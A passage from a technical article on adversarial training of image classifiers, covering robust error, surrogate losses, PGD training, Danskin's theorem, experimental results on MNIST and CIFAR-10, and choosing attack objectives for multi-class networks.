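# Adversarial training with surrogate losses: PGD training, TRADES and the theory of calibration and consistency

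## Robust error and why training replaces it with a surrogate loss

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a classifier, usually a neural network, resist small malicious changes to its input. The learner perturbs each training example in the way that most harms the network's prediction, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed example correctly. The two best-known versions are PGD adversarial training, named after the projected gradient descent attack it uses, and TRADES. Most of the research concerns image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network switch from the right label to a wrong one, often with high confidence.

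An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, which Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define as an input deliberately perturbed to cause a misclassification while still looking innocuous to a human inspector. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that random noise of the same size does far less harm, and that training on it gives a network far less protection against attacks. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by moving every pixel, in a single step, by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in whichever direction raised the loss. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on attacked digits reduced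 it to 17.9%.

### The perturbation set and the attacker

Nobody has a workable definition of "too small to notice", so researchers fix a perturbation set instead: the collection of changed inputs that the attacker may use. It is usually a ball of radius ε around the original input x,

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The radius limits the change to each coordinate under the ℓ∞ norm and the Euclidean length of the whole change under the ℓ2 norm.

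Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once. The usual formulation also requires the result to be a valid image, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Training*, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0.

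These radii are conventions. The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on the larger ImageNet photographs, and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values moves each by about 2.3/255, but the attacker could instead change a single value by half its range. Such thresholds are meant to keep the true label the same everywhere in the ball. Croce and colleagues call robustness to these small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real-world attacker could also rotate the picture or shift its colours.

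The standard attacker is a white-box attacker, which has full knowledge of the network, including its architecture, weights, loss function, gradients and any built-in defence. It acts after training and cannot alter the training data. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) also make the usual assumption that the attacker knows the input's true label. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The white-box assumption is pessimistic, but robustness that holds under it does not depend on keeping the network secret.

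### Natural error and robust error

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a score function f whose sign is the predicted label. The product y f(x) is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the size of the score. The natural error is the probability of a mistake on an unchanged input,

R_nat(f) = Pr[ y f(x) ≤ 0 ],

and the robust error is the probability that the attacker can produce a mistake somewhere in the ball,

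R_rob(f) = Pr[ some x′ in B(x, ε) has y f(x′) ≤ 0 ].

Natural accuracy is 1 − R_nat, and robust accuracy is 1 − R_rob. The original input lies in its own ball, so R_rob is never below R_nat, and the two are equal at ε = 0, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. With more than two classes, f returns one score per class and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The definitions carry over, with a wrong prediction replacing a non-positive margin. In much of the theoretical literature, the robust error is called the adversarial classification risk.

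Natural error can be minimised separately at each input by choosing the most probable label there. Robust error cannot, because an example at x counts as an error if f goes wrong anywhere in the ball around x, and the balls of neighbouring examples overlap. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three classes whose inputs follow bell curves on a line. The middle class holds 30% of the data and the outer two 35% each. The classifier with the lowest natural error assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. In this example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error, because the interval needs two boundaries and examples within ε of either one are open to attack.

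### Why nobody trains on the errors directly

Both errors are averages of a 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which can't minimize this loss directly because its derivative is zero wherever it exists (Frank, 2025, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*). A slight change to the weights usually moves no example across the decision boundary, so the number of mistakes stays the same. When an example does cross, the number jumps.

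Methods that avoid gradients run into computational hardness, even for halfspaces, the classifiers that label an input by which side of a hyperplane it falls on. Suppose some simple rule of the form "this feature and that feature" agrees with 99% of the labels in a dataset. Such a rule is itself a halfspace. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that it is still NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with even 51% of the labels, when always answering with the more common label already gets 50%. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find one on every such dataset unless P = NP.

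That result assumes no attacker. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, studied the same problem with an attacker, allowing the learner to defend a slightly smaller ball and to have slightly more error than the best halfspace. For ℓ2 attacks, their algorithm takes time exponential in 1/ε² but polynomial in the number of input dimensions d. For ℓ∞ attacks, d is raised to a power of order 1/ε². They proved, under a strong but common assumption in complexity theory, that an algorithm which must output a halfspace cannot do much better, so the ℓ∞ ball, the usual choice for images, is provably the harder case.

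These results concern worst-case data, and real photographs may be easier to handle. When some halfspace classifies every perturbed example correctly, polynomial-time algorithms exist. But no general method is known for minimising the 0-1 loss of a deep network, and the loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, which by itself rules out the usual method, gradient descent.

### Margin losses and cross-entropy

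Training instead uses a surrogate loss, a function φ of the margin that falls smoothly, or nearly so, as the margin grows, and minimises the average of φ(y f(x)). Four common choices appear below, in the scaling that Zhang and colleagues use, with their values at three margins used again in the worked example.

| Loss | φ(α) | α = 1.5 | α = 0.6 | α = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if α ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
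| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | 0.29 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1.29 |

All four surrogates equal 1 at a margin of zero and never increase as the margin grows, so each lies on or above the 0-1 loss everywhere. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are convex, meaning their graphs never bend downwards. The sigmoid loss is not convex and levels off at 2, so an input that the classifier gets very wrong has hardly more loss than one that it gets moderately wrong.

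With several classes, the usual surrogate is cross-entropy. The network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. For two classes, this is again the logistic loss, applied to the difference between the two scores. For three or more, the loss depends on all the scores, not only on the multi-class margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

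### The supremum-based surrogate

Putting φ in place of the 0-1 loss deals with natural error. For robust error the surrogate has to include the attacker too, and the common choice is the largest value of the loss over the ball,

φ̃(f, x, y) = sup over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ(y f(x′)).

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues call losses of this form supremum-based in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues built the training method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) on the same idea, with cross-entropy as the loss. Training becomes a nested problem in which the inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make this worst loss small on average.

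For two classes the inner problem does not depend on which surrogate one picks. If φ never increases, a smaller margin never gives a smaller loss, so the loss is largest where the margin is smallest:

sup φ(y f(x′)) = φ( smallest y f(x′) in the ball ).

A perturbation that minimises the margin is therefore a worst case for the 0-1 loss and for the hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses. The surrogates differ only in the loss they assign to a given worst-case margin.

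### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear score f(x) = w·x the smallest margin has a closed form. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ attack each coordinate of δ can move by ε independently, so the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight (for y = +1; with it for y = −1). Coordinate i then costs ε|wᵢ|, and the worst margin is

y w·x − ε‖w‖₁,

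where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) gives the input x = (1, 0.5), with label y = +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can reduce this margin by up to ε‖w‖₁ = 3ε. At ε = 0.3, the attacker's best move is to (0.7, 0.8), where the margin is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The input is still classified correctly, but its hinge loss has risen from 0 to 0.40. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6, the best move is to (0.4, 1.1), where the margin is −0.3 and the input counts towards the robust error. Under an ℓ2 attack, the Euclidean length of w, about 2.24, replaces ‖w‖₁, and a radius of 0.6 would leave a margin of about 0.16.

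The sum in ‖w‖₁ runs over every input dimension, so the damage can grow with the dimension while the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as their main explanation of adversarial examples. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, and it had an error of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the worst-case perturbation, which the formula gives exactly, raised the error to 99%.

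The formula also turns adversarial training of a linear model into ordinary minimisation of the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)). This resembles adding an L1 penalty on the weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the penalty here is inside the loss, so its effect fades on examples that the model already classifies with a wide margin. The effect of a penalty added outside the loss does not fade.

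### Deep networks, and what an attack can measure

A deep network's score is nonlinear inside the ball, so the direction that lowers the margin at x may not lower it a short distance away. One can still apply the linear formula to the tangent at x, which gives m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁, where m is the margin. Jung and Szyller use this quantity to find training examples that are probably near a decision boundary. It is adequate for that rough ranking, but it can fail completely as a measure of robustness. An example is the score f(x) = 1 − max(0, 10x − 1) of a single number x, which needs only one hidden unit, at the input x = 0 with label +1. The slope there is zero, so the tangent formula gives a margin of 1 for any ε, even though the score is −1 at x = 0.3.

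In general, no efficient exact method can replace the formula. Even with one hidden layer, the inner problem requires maximising a non-concave function, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) observe in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, for ℓ1 perturbations, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the size of the smallest successful change to within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless P = NP.

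So in practice people use an attack to search for bad perturbations. If it finds a misclassified point in the ball, the input is not robust, but if it finds none, such a point may still exist. In the one-unit example, an attack that follows the gradient from x = 0 never moves, so the input is counted as robust, although a start at a random point within 0.3 of it would land on the slope one time in three. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only tighten it, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states explicitly. This includes accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard benchmark attack. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no perturbation in the ball works for a given input, but Croce and colleagues note that these bounds often fall far below the true robust accuracy,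 particularly for networks not trained for certification.

### From the surrogate back to the error

Each loss in the table lies above the 0-1 loss, and taking the maximum over the ball preserves the inequality. The average supremum-based surrogate is therefore never below the robust error, so a value of 0.05 would guarantee a robust error of at most 5%. Mądry and colleagues rely on a guarantee of this kind when they write that a small adversarial loss rules out any successful attack within the ball. But the guarantee holds for the true maximum, and training uses only the largest loss its attack found, which may be smaller.

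The loss also stays well above zero on harder data. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the worst-case cross-entropy was log 2 or more on at least 54% of the test images. The bound guarantees little at such high values, so the case for the surrogate has to rest on the claim that reducing it also reduces the robust error.

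It need not do so at every step. Suppose one score function has a worst margin of 0.1 on each of ten inputs. Its average hinge loss is 0.9 and its robust error is zero. A second function has a worst margin of 2 on nine of the inputs and −1 on the tenth. Its average hinge loss is only 0.2, but its robust error is 10%. A function with a worst margin of at least 1 on every input would have zero hinge loss and zero robust error. Where the classes overlap, or lie closer together than the attacker can reach, no such function exists and the lowest attainable surrogate value stays above zero. Without an attacker, at ε = 0, driving any of the four losses in the table to its lowest attainable value also drives the natural error to its minimum, a property called consistency. With an attacker, does a low surrogate value still imply a low robust error?

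## PGD adversarial training

A low surrogate value is only useful if training can reach one. For a deep network both halves of the nested problem are hard, because the loss is neither concave in the perturbation nor convex in the weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote the problem as

min over θ of ρ(θ), with ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the cross-entropy loss and S for the allowed perturbations, usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around zero. The expectation E runs over the data distribution, and training replaces it with an average over the training set. They argued, mostly from experiments, that gradient methods solve this problem well enough in practice.

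Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the largest possible risk. It later became standard in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work under the worst values of uncertain data. For adversarial examples, the min-max form puts earlier attacks and defences in one framework. An attack is a method for the inner maximisation, and a defence that trains on attacked examples is a method for the outer minimisation that depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem.

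### From one gradient step to many

The simplest attack replaces the loss with its tangent at x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then L(θ, x + δ, y) is roughly L(θ, x, y) + δ·g. As with the linear classifier, the best move under an ℓ∞ limit changes every coordinate by the full ε, here in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives it as the exact solution of the linearised inner problem. The solution depends on the norm, as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation is a step of length ε along g.

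If the loss curves inside the ball, one long step can go badly wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

1. Random start: draw each coordinate of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Signed gradient step: compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and move every coordinate of δ by a fixed step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Projection: return δ to the nearest point of the ball, which for ℓ∞ means cutting each coordinate off at −ε or ε. Cut off any pixel that has left the valid range too.
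4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

PGD raises the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. Each coordinate moves by α whether its gradient is large or tiny.

The earlier one-unit network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 10x − 1) with label +1, shows the benefit of repeated steps. The input is x = 0, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. From a random start at 0.15, where the score is 0.5, the first step leads to 0.25, where the score is −0.5 and the prediction is already wrong. The second step leads to 0.35, which the projection moves back to 0.3, the worst point in the ball. If the random start is below 0.1, the gradient is zero and the point still doesn't move.

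*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* found that when an image resists the attack, PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling between the same few points on the surface of the ball. After the start, each step depends only on the current point, so once PGD returns to a point, it repeats the same steps forever. On twelve robust networks, with a limit of 1,000 steps, successful attacks took a median of two or three steps.

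### The training loop and its cost

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images, with random crops and flips.
2. Choose a random starting perturbation for each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take the seven PGD steps.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed images and update the weights by ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

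The loss doesn't include the unperturbed images. Seven steps of 2/255 add up to 14/255, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range can move most of the way to the other edge, 16/255 away. The attack runs only once each time an image comes up, because the image gets a new random start the next time.

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the image. The weight update needs one more of each. With seven PGD steps, adversarial training therefore takes eight forward-backward passes per image where ordinary training takes one, or 400,000 per epoch for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3, which takes 41 passes per image. The steps for an image must run sequentially because each starts where the last one ended. Training on FGSM examples needs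 only two passes per image, but it can collapse and leave the network with no robustness to PGD.

### The landscape of the inner problem

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, with no guarantee that it is close to the highest point in the ball. To see how much the local maxima differ, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five images from each dataset, starting from 100,000 random points per image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. For a given image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They were far lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

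The runs found many distinct maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball and at angles close to 90° to each other. On the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate maxima of nearly equal height, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist. A CIFAR-10 ball has 3,072 dimensions and 2^3072 corners, and 100,000 starts explore very little of it. The experiment is better evidence of what another PGD run will find than of the true maximum.

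### Danskin's theorem and the outer step

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant. Yet the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so when the weights change, it moves. The justification for ignoring this is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. The theorem assumes that S is compact (closed and bounded, like a ball), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is

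φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of h·∇θ g(θ, δ*).

If there is only one maximiser δ*, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇θ g(θ, δ*). One can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

This holds for the linear classifier. Its worst margin is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and the gradient of that margin with respect to w is yx − ε sign(w), which is y times the attacked input. For the earlier example with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, both calculations give (0.7, 0.8). If one of the weights is zero, the attacker can move that coordinate either way without changing the margin. The maximiser is then not unique, and ‖w‖₁ is not differentiable there.

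Deep networks break the theorem's conditions because ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the set of kinks has zero volume, so training should never land exactly on one. A more general version of the theorem covers functions with kinks, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that it still requires at least one exact solution of the inner problem, and that an inexact solution can produce a zero gradient and halt training.

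PGD does not provide such an exact solution. In the one-unit network, a run stuck at x = 0 leaves the hidden unit off, so the gradient with respect to its weights is zero. The update therefore does not correct the slope that lets an attacker reach a score of −1. Mądry and colleagues answer that if S is shrunk to a region S′ where the perturbation found is the true maximum, the update does reduce the worst loss over S′. This is true, but S′ changes with every random start and every update, so the argument doesn't identify a single quantity that training must reduce. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply but that the method seems to work anyway.

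### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for the case where several perturbations maximise the loss. They wrote that if the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is non-zero at one of these perturbations, a small step against that gradient reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step increases the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

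The error is in the last line of the proof, which shows that the worst-case loss rises along +h and concludes that it must fall along −h. This follows when there is a single maximiser, but when there are several, Danskin's formula takes the maximum over all of them separately for each direction, so the loss can rise in both directions. *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, lecture slides by Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives the simplest case. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step of any length in the direction −1 increases |θ|.

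In that case θ = 0 was already the best value, but the same thing can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations give the losses 2θ₁ + θ₂ and −2θ₁ + θ₂, up to a shared constant. The worst-case loss is then 2|θ₁| + θ₂, and the perturbations tie at θ = (0, 0). The gradient for the first one is (2, 1). A step along −(2, 1) reduces its loss at a rate of 5 but increases the other at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step along (0, −1) reduces both losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses the gradients at several maximisers to look for a step that reduces the worst-case loss.

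Exact ties should be rare. Pauwels (2021), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, proved that for a broad class of functions, including most objectives found in applications, the gradient at a maximiser is the true gradient everywhere outside a negligible set. But near-ties can do similar damage when the steps are of ordinary length. If the example starts at θ = (0.01, 0), the maximiser is unique and the gradient (2, 1) is correct. Yet a step of size 0.1 leads to (−0.19, −0.1) and raises the worst-case loss from 0.02 to 0.28, because the other perturbation now gives the higher loss. The landscape experiments found many distant maxima with almost the same loss, which makes the inner problem look easy but also suggests that near-ties are common, and so gives a reason to distrust individual outer steps. Cevher shows the same pattern as evidence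 that maximisers are typically not unique.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's activations using averages over the batch), DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they wrote that current theory can't explain why.

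DDi did poorly in a later test on text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained classifiers of film reviews and attacked them by changing words and letters. Under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, accuracy after DDi training was at first 66.7%. But the training had made the classifier extremely overconfident, which disrupted the attack's search. Rescaling the classifier's scores leaves every predicted label the same, and attacking a rescaled copy reduced accuracy to 22.9%, against 21.1% for ordinary training with normalised gradients. Accuracy after PGD training fell from 67.0% to 25.7% in the same test, which is only slightly better. Attacks on text differ a great deal from small changes to pixels, so the result doesn't settle the question for images.

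A training method can also succeed even if some of its steps go the wrong way. Pauwels analysed a procedure that repeatedly finds an exact global maximiser and takes a gradient step there, with step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. If the weights stay bounded, the worst-case loss converges, and the weights approach points where some weighted average of the gradients at the maximisers is zero. The proof assumes neither smoothness nor convexity, so it covers ReLU networks. This result predates the counterexample and partly answers it, but only for an attacker who always finds the true maximum.

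The small steps are essential. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if the learner fits the attacked data completely before the attacker moves again, training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. For example, suppose a feature equals 0.1y and ε = 0.3. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the attacker shifts it to −0.2y. The learner switches to a negative weight, the attacker shifts the feature to 0.4y, and the learner switches back. If the learner instead changes the weight only slightly after each attack, the weight ends up hovering around zero, which is correct for a feature this weak.

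### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' networks were much more robust than earlier ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their network had 98.8% natural accuracy, 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under their strongest attack (100 steps with 20 restarts). A network with the same architecture but ordinary training fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, natural accuracy was 87.3%, and robust accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against a 20-step version. Larger networks and additional data have since raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably.

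Restarts made the attack stronger even though the losses were tightly clustered. On MNIST, going from one start to 20 cut accuracy under the 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%. A small difference in loss is enough to determine whether an input near the decision boundary is misclassified.

The MNIST network was robust partly because it thresholded its input, which suits the dataset. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three compared single pixels with a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so thresholding removes many perturbations entirely. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD caused it to misclassify every test image. Thresholds can also hide the gradient from an attack. PGD greatly overestimated the adversarially trained network's resistance to ℓ2 perturbations, compared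 with an attack that uses only predicted labels.

Robust classifiers also need more capacity. A simple boundary may separate the training points but cut through the balls around them, and a boundary that avoids all the balls can be far more complicated. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one about ten times as wide:

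| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of natural accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. On the training images, however, it cut the average loss under attack from 1.11 to 0.02. Judging by PGD attacks, the wide network had nearly solved the min-max problem on its training set, but it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

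### The conjecture about first-order attacks

Because the losses clustered, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is effectively a universal first-order attack, meaning that no other attack using only gradients of the loss will find perturbations with much higher loss. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. Their tests were consistent with the conjecture. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has a different objective, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.8%, about the same as PGD did. Perturbations computed on other networks did much less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.2% or more.

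Later measurements support a weaker form of this claim. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* compared 1,000-step PGD with the stronger set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. The robust accuracies were within one percentage point on four of five ImageNet networks and within three points on CIFAR-10, but the gap reached seven points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Small differences between gradient attacks can also change the measured accuracy a lot. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and uses momentum, reduced one CIFAR-10 network to 58.4% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for plain PGD. On another network it was the weaker attack, reducing accuracy to only 70.1%, compared with 59.1% for plain PGD.

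Researchers often check an attack by giving it more steps and restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) did this for a CIFAR-10 network and concluded from a slight drop in robust accuracy that the attack was close to its full strength. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) shows why that inference is risky. For smooth losses, it bounds the rise in loss along a PGD path in terms of the gradients on that path, and it shows that steps in conflicting directions cover less distance. A network can therefore resist PGD because the gradients on the path are small or inconsistent, even if a damaging perturbation exists elsewhere in the ball.

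Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete 20-step paths for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. The loss levelled off before the last step, much as Mądry and colleagues had seen. Under attacks at ε = 0.1, networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 had very similar loss curves. Their robust accuracies under those attacks were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are to be expected. Durgule concludes that such curves are a poor guide to robustness, but bases this on accuracies under attacks at ε = 0.2, which were 8.4% and 68.2%. The study used only PGD, so it can't show whether a different gradient attack would have been stronger.

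When the loss levels off, PGD has stopped making progress on that loss, which is usually cross-entropy. With more than two classes, a perturbation that leaves the predicted label correct can produce a higher cross-entropy than one that makes the prediction wrong.

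## What the attack should maximise when there are more than two classes

With two classes, maximising cross-entropy finds a misclassified point whenever the ball contains one, because the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69) at every correctly classified point and at least ln 2 at every misclassified one. With three classes the two ranges overlap. Suppose the true class is the first, and the ball contains one point where the network's probabilities are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and another where they are (0.45, 0.55, 0). The network classifies the first point correctly with a cross-entropy of 1.08, and misclassifies the second with a cross-entropy of 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the correctly classified point over the misclassified one.

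The overlap between the losses of correctly classified and misclassified points grows with the number of classes K. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a network can classify a point correctly while giving the true class barely more than 1/K, so the loss there can be arbitrarily close to ln K. That is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, while the loss at a misclassified point can still be as low as ln 2. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, but the prediction changes only when the probability of some other class exceeds it.

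Even a linear classifier can have this problem. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is the true one. The attacker can move the input anywhere within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still right. At (0.57, −0.43) cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the scores are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier wrongly predicts the third class. More steps or restarts would not help an attack that maximises cross-entropy, because (0, −0.2) is already the exact maximum.

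### The case for two objectives

Robey and colleagues conclude that attacker and defender should not share a loss. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.
2. Maximising an upper bound need not produce an error, because the bound can be large where the 0-1 loss is zero.
3. Training on the perturbations found in this way therefore need not make the network more robust.
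4. To keep its guarantees, the defender should minimise an upper bound on the error, and the attacker should maximise the error itself or a lower bound on it.

An attack needs a loss that is higher at every misclassified point than at any correctly classified point. Cross-entropy lacks this property for three or more classes, which is why maximising it can fail, as in the linear example. The failure does not come from cross-entropy being an upper bound on the 0-1 loss once it is divided by ln 2. With two classes the hinge and logistic losses are upper bounds too, and maximising either one finds an error whenever the ball contains one. The margin has the required property, although it can exceed 1 and so is not a lower bound on the 0-1 loss.

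Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, maximise a lower bound. They reflect the surrogate about the origin, which turns φ(α) into −φ(−α). With two classes, the exact maximum is still at the smallest margin in the ball, but the gradients change. Where the margin is large, the logistic loss is almost flat but its reflection is steep. This allowed them to prove that the PGD attack converges when they train two-layer networks.

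### From margins to BETA

For each wrong class j, let

M_j(x′) = f_j(x′) − f_y(x′),

the score of class j minus the score of the true class y. Leaving ties aside, the network misclassifies x′ exactly when some M_j(x′) is positive. Now take the largest value of M_j over all wrong classes and all points in the ball. If it is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, the ball contains none.

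Robey and colleagues prove this for any network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had already noted that the maximum is positive if an adversarial example exists. The proof identifies the right quantity to maximise, but doesn't show that gradient steps will reach the maximum.

The training problem becomes

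min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ], where δ* maximises max_j M_j(x + δ) over the ball.

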